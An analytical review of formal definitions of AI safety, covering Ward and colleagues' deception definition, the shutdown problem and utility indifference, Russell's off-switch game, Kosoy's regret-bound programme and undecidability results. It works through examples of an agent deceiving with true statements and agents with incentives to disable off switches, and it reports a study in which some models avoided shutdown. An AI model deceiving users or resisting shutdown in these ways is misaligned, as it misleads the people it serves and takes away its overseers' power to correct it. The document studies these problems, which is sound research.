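*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal definition of deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and tests it in two small games. Under this definition, an agent S deceives a target T about a statement φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

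The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would if it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if getting that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy. The test is whether the agent would be content with a different policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

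In the first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, but T sees only whether S defends or retreats. T wants to attack S only if S is weak. S scores 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. If a weak S retreats, T can tell it is weak and attacks, so S scores 1. If a weak S defends, T believes it is strong and does not attack, so S scores 2. S's best policy is therefore to defend whether it is strong or weak.

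A weak S that defends meets the definition of deception. T holds back, as it would if it saw that S was strong, but it would attack if it saw that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. S defends to prevent the attack, since it would rather retreat and score 3 if T were certain not to attack. S also does not believe that it is strong.

Because these conditions concern only behaviour, a program can check them. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that goes through every setting of a game, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. S then learned the best honest policy in both games. A comparison method, which removes S's ability to influence T during training, also worked in the first game. In the second, S could score only by telling T something useful, so it learned nothing under that method. The definition therefore separates deception from helpful communication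 in these games, which a rule against changing people's minds cannot do. However, the check needs an honest policy to start from. Each game also has only one step and a handful of settings, while a conversation has far too many settings to go through.

### Misleading truths and missing beliefs

Suppose an AI agent working for a landlord wants a tenant to rent a flat with damp walls. The tenant asks about damp, the agent replies that the landlord repainted every wall last month, and the tenant signs the lease. The reply is true, so a test for false statements would not catch it, but it is deception under Ward and colleagues' definition. The tenant acts as if the flat were dry and would have refused it on seeing the damp. The agent would have had no reason to be evasive if the tenant had been certain to sign anyway. The agent also does not act as if it believed the flat were dry, because it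 would have answered "no" if that were the case.

The definition may be too broad, though, because it requires S to cause T's decision but doesn't require S to cause T's false belief. If the tenant already believes the flat is dry, and the agent only lowers the rent to get a signature, all three conditions can still hold. Some people would call this deception by silence, while others would call it ordinary bargaining. The law may require a landlord to disclose some faults but not others.

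Defining belief through behaviour can also make an honest mistake count as deception. In the first game, S can see that it is weak, but it defends whether it is weak or strong. Because its behaviour doesn't depend on its type, S counts as having no belief about its type. Likewise, a salesperson who sincerely thinks a used car is sound, but would praise it either way, counts as having no belief about the car's condition. If the car is faulty, the praise counts as deception under this definition.

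A language model may act as if a statement is true under one wording of a question and false under another. To apply the test, someone has to decide which prompts count as observing that φ is true, and how consistent the model's answers must be before it counts as having a belief.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without reference to intent. It counts a signal from an AI system as deceptive if the signal leads the receiver to form a false belief and to act in a way that benefits the system. This definition is easier to apply than one that requires intent, but it also covers a shopping assistant that misreads a label and makes a sale as a result. A customer may not care whether the assistant meant to mislead, but a specification that forbade deception in this sense would be impossible to meet, because no system can avoid every mistake.

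### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function and has a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
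4. It has an incentive to make sure that any agents it builds, including its own successors, also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple approach is to give the agent a utility function U_N for its normal goal, which applies until someone presses the shutdown button, and another function U_S, which then rewards a proper shutdown. If the agent expects 10 points from normal work and 2 from shutting down, it gains by hiding the button. If shutting down is worth 50 points instead, it gains by pressing the button itself or by behaving so badly that the programmers press it.

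Utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, removes both incentives by making the two cases equally valuable. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes a first action a, the programmers press the button or not, and the agent then acts again. Its utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if someone does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

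Here E[U_N | not pressed; a] is the utility the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, then f(a) is 8, and the agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. It still shuts down on command, because f(a) is fixed by then and only U_S depends on what it does next.

The scheme fails the fourth requirement, which concerns any new agents that the original agent builds. Because of the correction f(a), the value of a first action is always E[U_N | not pressed; a], whatever would happen after a shutdown. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. If it makes machines that stop on command, it expects 10 points from normal work and 2 from a shutdown. If it makes machines that ignore the button, it saves a little effort and expects 10.01 from normal work, but a shutdown would be a disaster worth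 −1,000. The correction for the second option is 1,010.01, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it therefore builds the machines that ignore the button.

A coin toss shows that the scheme also breaks the requirements against influencing the button. Suppose U_N gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; a] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. For the same reason, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads.

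Soares and colleagues thought calculating the expected values differently might solve the coin problem, but expected the problem with the machines to be harder. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later designed a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the safety features.

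The requirements are also open to dispute. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to turn it off. The term "shut down" also needs a definition. On a building site, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but Soares and colleagues point out that dismantling everything safely might require part of the agent to keep running for days.

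### Nayebi's five terms

Nayebi (2025) argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward signal can meet all five requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its reward. Nayebi instead proposes five separate terms that reward, in order of priority, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule.

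The first guarantee covers a single round of an off-switch game, in which the assistant can act, wait for approval or turn itself off. Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth, leave the switch alone and avoid side effects, and then to do the task as well as these rules allow. Waiting is expected, because the first term gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down. The proof is useful because it shows that no other incentive in the game outweighs this term, even when the human and the assistant have different information.

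An obedient assistant can still do harm if people approve the wrong actions. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi assumes that the human refuses any action that looks worse than a shutdown, given what the human knows, and that a shutdown is not harmful on average. The first assumption would probably fail for someone who approves hundreds of requests an hour, and the second would fail for an assistant that controls a ventilator.

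Another theorem covers many rounds, learned approximations of the five terms, and assistants that create copies of themselves. The copies obey shutdown commands because the designers make them inherit the same terms, which avoids the failure of utility indifference. But the theorem's conditions are very restrictive. They require the discount factor γ to be below 1/9, so a reward one round later must count less than a ninth as much as one now. This limit follows because three safety margins must be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task reward. One of these margins is always smaller than the weight on side effects, which is less than B/4 because the other three safety weights are larger. Therefore 2γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/4, which gives the limit of 1/9.

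An agent with such a low γ gives a reward two rounds away little more than 1% of its full weight, but planning a long project requires a γ close to 1. The bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round. For ten rounds, it is over 400 million times looser than for one, so even tiny errors in the learned terms would make the bound useless.

Nayebi also acknowledges that current ways of measuring honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents that use tools for hours will need better data. Robots and coding agents have far more possible actions than the measure of side effects can yet handle. If an attacker rewrites the terms, no general method can decide whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave.

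The truthfulness term also tests only whether each statement is literally true, so the landlord's agent would get full marks for its reply about the fresh paint. Soares and colleagues warned about this kind of design in 2015, arguing that if an agent still has a reason to mislead people, a penalty for deception only gives it a reason to look for methods that the definition doesn't cover. The approval term makes this problem more pressing in Nayebi's scheme, because the assistant must wait for permission and can still gain by influencing the person who gives it.

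### Finding the concepts in a trained network

All these definitions refer to things such as beliefs, intentions and the causes of an outcome. In a small game, the designer names the variables, so it is clear which one represents whether S is weak. The variables in a trained network have no such names, so before anyone can prove that the network is honest or corrigible, they have to decide which of its features, or which facts about its behaviour, correspond to the terms in the definition.

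Nayebi proposes a measurable signal for each of the five terms. The signal for deference is the probability that a language model assigns to the token that ends its output. The signal for truthfulness is accuracy on factual questions, and the signal for side effects is a distance between the model's internal states. These signals take little compute, but each can fail to match the concept it is meant to measure. An agent can end its output after starting a program that keeps running. A model can answer general-knowledge questions accurately and still mislead a user about what it has just done. Deleting a database may change the model's internal state no more than deleting a temporary file does. Nayebi describes the remaining work as a standard machine-learning problem of estimating the terms accurately, but checking an estimate of deference requires an independent standard, as does checking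 a classifier of harmful answers.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of a decision as the harm predicted by the agent's own model of the world, compared with a baseline decision that had a harmless outcome. This definition makes sense for determining whether an agent expects to cause harm. But an agent with a faulty model could cause a disaster while its expected harm was zero, so a safety specification would also need a model that is correct about the world.

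Ward and colleagues' behavioural definitions do not require looking inside the network, but they are hard to apply to a trained one. Testing for intention means working out which policy the agent would have chosen if the target's decision had been guaranteed. In a small game, researchers can change the rules and recalculate the best policy. With a language model, they could retrain it under the changed conditions or describe those conditions in a prompt. Retraining shows what the training process would have produced, while prompting shows how the existing model responds to a description, so the two methods may give different answers about what the model intends.

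Experiments on shutdown face a similar problem. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. The original results could mean that the models were trying to stay on or that they misunderstood which instruction took priority, and only the first would violate the requirement that an agent have no incentive to prevent its shutdown.

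Researchers can also search for a concept inside the network, as Nazeri and colleagues did with their direction for harmful answers. To find a direction for "the model believes this statement", researchers would need examples where they already know what the model believes. They could use simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, and assume that a capable model believes them. But a direction that works for capitals may not work when a model has a reason to hide what it believes, and reliable examples are hardest to find in those cases.

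## Safety defined as a bound on loss to the user

Definitions of harm, deception and corrigibility each single out one kind of behaviour, and someone has to decide where it begins. Another approach lists no harms. It requires an AI system to do nearly as well for its user as the best policy it could have followed:

(value of the best possible policy) − (value of the system's policy) ≤ ε,

where "value" means value to the user and ε is a small number. Lying to the user and deleting the wrong folder can both break this rule for the same reason, which is that the user ends up with less than they could have had. The rule therefore needs no separate clause for either.

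The rule requires more than safety in the narrow sense, because a system that does nothing may harm nobody and still fall far short of the best policy. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme built on such rules, defends the extra requirement in an interview with Will Petillo. She says that a program that does nothing is easy to write, but people will need AI capable enough to protect them from dangerous systems.

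### Russell's provably beneficial machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that people cannot put everything they value into words, so they should not try to give a machine a complete objective. He proposes three principles, which he first set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
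2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell calls such machines "provably beneficial", and the book sketches the theorem he would like someone to prove. The theorem assumes a machine with certain components, connected in a certain way, whose learning algorithms optimise certain internal rewards. Given a few more conditions, the machine's behaviour would, with very high probability, be almost as good for humans as the best behaviour possible on any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities.

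Russell presents this theorem as a template. Engineers could fill in the components, connections and rewards for a particular design. The "few more conditions" are harder to specify, because they would have to describe the machine's surroundings and the people in them. The hardest term to specify is "value for humans", which the theorem assumes is already defined.

The choice of benchmark matters too. In slides for a conference, Russell (2017) gives a different "desired theorem", that the human is provably better off with the robot than without it. Neither theorem implies the other. If the best policy would be worth 100 to the user and having no robot would be worth 95, a robot that achieves 90 is within 10 of the best but leaves the user worse off than having no robot.

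A definition of "value for humans" has to account for people as they are. Russell (2019), in another set of slides, describes them as irrational, inconsistent and sometimes nasty, with preferences that change. He mentions the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea of "two selves", which can disagree about, say, a holiday that was miserable at the time but pleasant to remember. Russell also suggests giving no weight to sadism, pride and envy. Few people would object to ignoring sadism, but what one person calls envy another may call a sense of fairness, and a formula would have to distinguish the two.

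If a system serves several people, someone must also choose how much weight to give each person's utility. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that if the people agree about the probabilities, any policy that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights. If they disagree about the probabilities, Russell and two colleagues showed that the weights should shift over time towards those whose predictions turn out to be correct.

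### The off-switch game

Russell's second principle is supposed to remove a machine's incentive to disable its off switch. Russell (2017) uses a small game to show how uncertainty does this.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. As in Nayebi's version of the game, it can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's true value, they will allow it when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −20. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot defers.

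The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If the system defers, an informed human allows an action worth U when U is positive and otherwise switches the system off, which is worth 0. Deferring yields the larger of U and 0, so on average it is at least as good as acting or switching off. Russell compares this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative value to someone who can use it.

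Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e. This stays above zero until e reaches about 43%, so in this example the robot should defer even to quite a poor judge. A robot that is more confident in the action has less patience:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Robot defers if e is below |
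|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

As the robot learns more about what people want, it will tend to become more confident, so a lower rate of human error will be enough to make it bypass the switch. If its probabilities are right, bypassing the switch is good for the human on average. But people want an off switch mainly for when the robot's probabilities are wrong.

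Suppose the action is really worth −20, but the robot's prior (its initial probabilities) allows only two values, +10 with probability 0.6 and +5 with probability 0.4. The robot then expects 8 from either acting or deferring, because it expects an informed human to approve the action at both values. If waiting reduces the payoff even slightly, the robot will act. If it does wait and sees the human reach for the switch, it can only conclude that the human is making a mistake, because both values it considers possible are positive. It still expects 8 from the action, so it has a reason to block the switch.

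Including the true value in the prior helps but may not be enough. Suppose the prior gives −20 a probability of 1%, with the probabilities of the other two values reduced in proportion. If the robot thinks humans err 1% of the time, seeing someone reach for the switch raises the probability of −20 to 50%. The action's expected value is then −6, so the robot accepts the shutdown. If it thinks humans err 5% of the time, the probability of −20 rises only to 16%, the expected value is still about 3.5, and the robot prefers to go ahead. The theorem is correct in all these cases, but it guarantees a good result only if the human is well informed and the robot's prior is sensible.

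### Regret and regret bounds

Learning theory has a name for the quantity in the rule at the start of this section. The regret of a policy π in an environment μ over T steps is

Reg(π, μ, T) = V(best policy, μ, T) − V(π, μ, T),

where V is the expected total value. A regret bound is a proof that the regret stays below some limit B(T) in every environment in a stated class. Usually B(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

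For example, one slot machine pays a point with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, but the player doesn't know which is which. The best policy, always playing the first machine, earns 6,000 points on average over 10,000 plays. A player who tries each machine 500 times and then sticks with the one that paid more loses 50 points on average during the trials and less than one point afterwards from the chance of choosing wrongly, so the regret is about 51. The best algorithms provably keep the regret over T plays to at most a small multiple of √T, whatever the two machines' probabilities are. √T is 1% of T at 10,000 plays and 0.1% at a million.

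A regret bound can limit the probability of disaster without a list of possible disasters. Suppose that the best policy always gets the highest possible score, and call any outcome that scores at least a million points below that a catastrophe. If the system causes a catastrophe with probability q, its regret is at least q × 1,000,000. A proof that its regret is at most 100 therefore shows that q is at most one in 10,000. This covers catastrophes that nobody has thought of, provided that their scores under V reflect how bad they are for the user. If a disaster is wrongly scored as harmless, the bound does not limit its probability.

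The main obstacle to such a bound is irreversible mistakes. The slot-machine player can learn by trying both machines, but trial and error doesn't work when a single wrong choice can do permanent damage. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, calls such mistakes traps and gives a minimal example. In one world, action A leads to a reward of −1 on every later step and action B to +1, and the choice can't be undone. In another world, the rewards are swapped. A system that picks A with probability q has an expected regret of 2q per step in the first world and 2(1 − q) in the second. These add up to 2, so the expected regret is at least 1 per step in at least one of the worlds, and no regret bound that covers both can be lower than that.

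Kosoy's earlier work on "delegative" learning avoids this problem with a human adviser. At each step, the system either acts or hands the decision to the adviser, who has the same options, such as the keys on a keyboard. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never falls into a trap and sometimes takes the best action. The system can then learn to do well while sticking to actions that it is fairly confident the adviser might take, and she proved a regret bound under these assumptions.

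A later scheme allows for people who sometimes fall into traps. Suppose that a person working alone has at most a 1% chance of falling into one in the next hour. The system draws five plans at random from its model of what the person might do and carries out the one it thinks they will be happiest with afterwards. If the model is accurate, the chance that any of the five leads into a trap is at most 5%. The system can therefore compare a known limit on the extra risk with the expected benefit, and take over only if the benefit is larger. Kosoy is aiming for what she calls the Hippocratic principle, which is that the AI should not, by the user's own beliefs, make things worse than if the user carried on alone. This would rule out the robot that leaves its user with 90 instead of 95.

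### What Kosoy's programme has to define

Kosoy's larger goal is a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan. She expects such a theory to yield a rigorous definition of an aligned agent, and then algorithms that provably meet it. She proposes calling an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's beliefs.

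In Kosoy's definition, the AI starts from the user's beliefs. If it then sees more evidence than the user has seen, it will reach better conclusions, and the user would have reached the same ones from that evidence. An AI with a very different starting point might come to believe something that the user would never have accepted, and act on it.

The criterion involves a user, a utility function and a set of beliefs, and Kosoy accepts that the theory has to define all three. Her proposal for doing so, Computational Superimitation (formerly Physicalist Superimitation), was still informal when she described it in 2023.

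Kosoy's proposal treats the user as a computation that the universe is running. A mathematical "agent detector" would take a hypothesis about the universe and return all the computations in it that count as agents. To pick out the user, Kosoy imagines that the AI starts up in a room with one person, who can read its screen while it watches them through a camera. For a short time, the AI and this person influence each other much more directly than the AI and anyone else do. The AI would adopt the person's values as they were before it had any influence on them, so it would gain nothing by manipulating the person into wanting something easier to provide. Kosoy points out an obvious difficulty, which is that the room must not contain any other agent. A person today might well have an AI agent on their phone.

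Working out the user's values from their behaviour is harder. Any behaviour is perfect for someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued from examples like this that behaviour alone can't reveal values. Kosoy disagrees, and proposes to prefer goals that are simple and that the behaviour serves better than any simple program could. The goal "do exactly this" is then a poor explanation of complicated behaviour, because describing the goal takes as long as describing the behaviour.

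She also conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two different utility functions, the two must be essentially the same. Readers soon found that this was false as stated. If a policy is ideal for one utility function, it remains ideal when that function is changed to make the outcomes of an action the policy never takes worse. Kosoy accepted the correction and suggested that other versions might be true. The counterexample matters in practice because a powerful AI will have options that its user never had, and the user's past actions provide the least evidence about how to value those options.

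Kosoy herself raises a further problem. A user's behaviour reveals their utility function perfectly only if they already pursue it perfectly, and then an AI has nothing to improve. With an ordinary, fallible user, errors in the inferred values might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more skilfully. To solve this, she proposes modelling the AI and the user as doing the same kind of reasoning, with the AI on faster hardware.

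The prior is the third missing piece. Kosoy starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run AIXI. Kosoy wants a "frugal" prior instead, broad enough to describe the real world but structured so that a practical algorithm can learn from it. A world with a short description can still be hard to learn. A lock with a 40-digit binary password takes little more than 40 bits to describe, but finding the password takes about half a trillion guesses on average. Kosoy thinks deep learning may already rely on something like the right prior, but nobody has been able to write it down.

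Even a good prior will leave out the exact truth, because the world is far more complicated than any agent's model of it and contains the agent itself. Kosoy addresses this with infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis might state that every second digit in a sequence is zero and assume nothing about the others. The agent then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case, much as the delivery robot's safety proof had to hold whether or not a pedestrian stepped out.

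She also considers bounds that tolerate a wrong model. If d is the distance between the true world and the closest hypothesis, the regret after T steps is at most d × T plus a term that grows more slowly than T. Such a bound is attractive because it limits the loss that the model's error can cause, but the limit can be high. With d = 0.01, the first term reaches 10,000 after a million steps, which is compatible with a 1% chance of the million-point catastrophe.

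### Where the programme stands

In 2023 Kosoy wrote that the programme had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project, but that most of the work remained. Since then, the clearest progress has been on regret bounds. The theory of *decision-estimation coefficients*, by Dylan Foster and colleagues, gives nearly tight bounds for a very wide range of learning problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though Kosoy notes in *New Paper* (2025) that its bounds are not quite as tight. There is also now a working infra-Bayesian agent, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests on pairs of slot machines. With a single ordinary hypothesis set, the agent made exactly the same choices as a standard Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts. It could also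 learn when some of the odds were left unspecified.

These results make learning theory more general, but they require the measure of value to be given. They provide little help in finding the user or inferring the user's values.

*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application by Kosoy, describes the programme's team as two people, herself and Alex Appel. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, some of it from ARIA. The application asked for a third researcher's salary and raised nothing. Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably still decades away. If it comes much sooner, two people are unlikely to finish the programme in time.

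AI systems that can prove long-open conjectures might speed up this research. One reviewer of Kosoy's 2023 overview suggested that automated researchers should work on exactly the problems it lists. This could help a great deal with problems already stated precisely, but it would help less in deciding whether a definition of "the user" refers to the right thing, since a proof checker can't test that.

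### Shah's challenge

In an online exchange with Kosoy, Rohin Shah said he would change his mind about theoretical guarantees if he saw a mathematical definition of safety that he thought captured safety without "passing the buck", that is, without relying on another term that is just as hard to define. He would also accept code that takes in an AI system and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", if he could trust the answer. The code could use any amount of computing power and could reject some safe systems, as long as it was not too conservative.

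Unlimited computing power removes the practical difficulties of verification and leaves only the question of what to check. For a regret bound, the code would simulate the AI system in every environment in the class, work out how well the best policy would do in each, and output "safe" if the system never fell short of the best policy by more than ε. To run it, someone would have to supply the class of environments and the user's utility function. If a programmer has to write these by hand, the definition leaves the problem of specifying safety to them. Kosoy's programme is an attempt to supply both mathematically, by deriving the user's values from a description of the universe and a procedure for finding the user in it. If it succeeded, it would answer Shah.

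Kosoy asked whether a regret bound would count if it rested on assumptions that Shah agreed were realistic. "Probably?" Shah replied, adding that realistic assumptions that captured safety would be enough, even without a proof of the bound. They largely agreed about what success would look like but disagreed about whether anyone could find such assumptions for a system that acts in a complicated world.

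Kosoy also applied the demand for precision to Shah's preferred goal, "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its user wants. Kosoy described a system that learns values from behaviour but pursues something completely different because it has a bad model of how people behave. Kosoy asked whether this system was trying to do what the user wants and failing, or not trying at all. Shah thought it was not aligned but conceded that the boundary was fuzzy. An informal goal can also defer the main difficulty, and this is harder to notice when nobody has stated the goal precisely.

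### The resonating bridge

Shah illustrated his worry about assumptions with a bridge. A designer assumes that the forces on the bridge will never exceed some value K and proves that it will not collapse. The bridge collapses anyway because of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into a large swing.

Kosoy answered that this could not happen if the proof covered all outside forces below K, because those include rhythmic forces. The designer would not need to know about resonance, since it follows from the equations of motion. A simple calculation supports her. In a lightly damped structure (one with a damping ratio of 1%), a force that would bend the bridge by 1 cm if it were steady can make it swing by 50 cm if it repeats at the bridge's natural frequency. If the bridge could not survive the larger swing, any attempt to prove that it withstands every pattern of force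 below K would fail, revealing the problem before anyone built the bridge.

Shah said he meant a designer who chose K, or the model, without thinking of resonance. People who had not yet seen a bridge fall from resonance built bridges that fell. Either they could not have proved those bridges safe, or their proofs would have used false assumptions, and he expected the same two possibilities with AI. His point still holds in a slightly different example. In strong wind, a bridge deck can start to twist in a way that makes the wind push harder on it and twist it further. If the designer set K by measuring the wind's force on a stationary deck, K is too low, and the proof, which covers only forces below K, no longer applies.

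Kosoy thought that theory lets engineers replace a long list of possible failures with a short list of assumptions. Those assumptions may not always be true, but she thought engineers could calculate how much a slight error in one would matter, then check by other means that the actual error is small enough. She made a similar comparison with cryptography to Petillo, since cryptographers rely on conjectures that they can't prove but that are precise and have strong evidence behind them. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she writes that before trusting an AI she would want a detailed theory whose assumptions have been tested against experiments and other sciences.

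Shah replied that people extrapolate successfully all the time without theorems, for instance when they write new programs. Kosoy had joked that she made a sandwich that morning without any mathematical theory, and he asked what made AI risk different. Her answer became the essay *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, which argues that making a sandwich resembles tasks human brains evolved to do, depends mostly on human tastes, and allows any number of failures that do little harm. Predicting what powerful artificial agents will do is unlike anything in our evolutionary past, mostly concerns minds in general rather than human tastes, and may not allow even one serious failure. Kosoy concedes that trial and error has taken deep learning a long way with little theory. The difference in how much failure is tolerable seems the most important, because it would remain even if people's intuitions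 about AI turned out to be quite good.

Shah also argued that an imperfect method may be the better choice. In Shah's example, someone has to say whether most of 21 coin flips came up heads. An easily built machine reports each flip with a 1% chance of error, while a perfect machine has a 50% chance of being ready in time. Using the easily built machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 75% for relying on the perfect one, because the person has to guess if it isn't ready. Kosoy agreed that people short of time might have to combine unrealistic models, experiments and informal reasoning, but saw no reason to give up on better models so soon.

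### "A human thinking for a day is safe"

Shah thought informal arguments had another advantage because they could use assumptions that no one can write in mathematics, such as "a human thinking for a day is safe". He said a theorist is limited to assumptions like a bound on how quickly a function can change.

Kosoy saw no difficulty in stating the assumption mathematically, because a theorist can choose a theory's basic terms and make "a human thinking for a day" one of them. Shah objected that a theory about the AI systems people are actually building has to be about neural networks, and that no term for describing weights and layers means "a human thinking for a day".

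She replied by connecting the two with a function. Let h be the function that takes a situation and returns the action a person would choose after a day's thought. Assume h is safe, meaning its choices lose little long-term value. Suppose also that someone has proved that a certain kind of network, trained in a certain way, can learn any function in some class F to a given accuracy. If h belongs to F, a network trained to imitate the person will be nearly as safe as the person.

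For example, suppose that h loses at most 1 point compared with the best policy, that the network chooses differently from h in at most one case in 1,000, and that each different choice adds at most 500 points to the loss. The network then loses at most 1 + 0.001 × 500 = 1.5 points on average. The calculation doesn't involve neurons in the person's brain or individual weights in the network, so the assumption can be stated about a neural network, as Kosoy says. Kosoy called the example trivial apart from the theorem about networks, and said that more complicated settings could give less trivial results.

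Shah accepted that one can write such bridging assumptions but expected to find at least one implausible, in this case that h belongs to F. The evidence so far partly supports him. Kosoy told Petillo that, except in very simple cases such as networks with two or three layers, researchers don't understand which functions networks can learn, and that there are proofs that no algorithm can learn every function a network can represent. So nobody can yet say what F is for the networks people use, or whether it contains a day of human thought. Shah had predicted that any general theorem of this kind would either need an impractical number of examples or rest on a condition that real tasks don't meet. Kosoy disagreed, but welcomed the prediction because research could prove it wrong.

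The size of the loss from a wrong choice matters just as much. If a choice that differs from the person's could lose a million points instead of 500, the same network might lose 1,001 points on average. To get back to 1.5, it would have to match the person in all but one case in two million. Even then, the guarantee covers only situations like those in training. The assumption that h "loses little long-term value" also needs a measure of value, which in Kosoy's theory has to come from the part that identifies the user and infers what the user wants.

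## What the impossibility theorems show

Shah and Kosoy disagree about whether anyone will find a mathematical definition of safety. Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out guarantees for advanced AI under any definition of safety. Most of their arguments start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

### From halting to harm

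In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose such a program existed, and call it Halts(P, x), where P is a program's code and x is its input. Then someone could write a program G that takes any code P, runs Halts(P, P), loops forever if the result is "yes" and stops if the result is "no". When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if Halts(G, G) returns "yes" and stops if Halts(G, G) returns "no". Both results are wrong, so Halts cannot exist.

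A perfect checker for unsafe acts cannot exist either. Take erasing a disk as the unsafe act, and suppose that a program Erases(Q) always finishes and correctly reports whether program Q ever erases the disk. It would solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any program P and input x.
2. Write a new program Q that simulates P on x without letting the simulated program reach the disk. If the simulation ever ends, Q erases the disk.
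3. Run Erases on the code of Q. Nobody has to run Q itself.
4. If the answer is "yes", P stops on x. If it is "no", P runs forever.

The conclusion in step 4 is right because Q erases the disk exactly when P stops. Halts cannot exist, so Erases cannot exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a short program that nobody can currently classify as safe or unsafe. Adapted to the disk, the program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and erases the disk if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Anyone can follow each step of the program, but to know whether it is safe they would have to settle the conjecture.

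### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that all such properties are undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof uses the same construction. Take the property "prints a number at some point". A program that runs forever without printing anything lacks this property, and some other program, A, has it. Given a program P and an input x, we can write a new program that silently simulates P on x and, if the simulation ends, behaves like A. The new program prints a number exactly when P stops on x, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. For a property that the silent program has, the proof uses a program A that lacks it and reverses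 the checker's answers.

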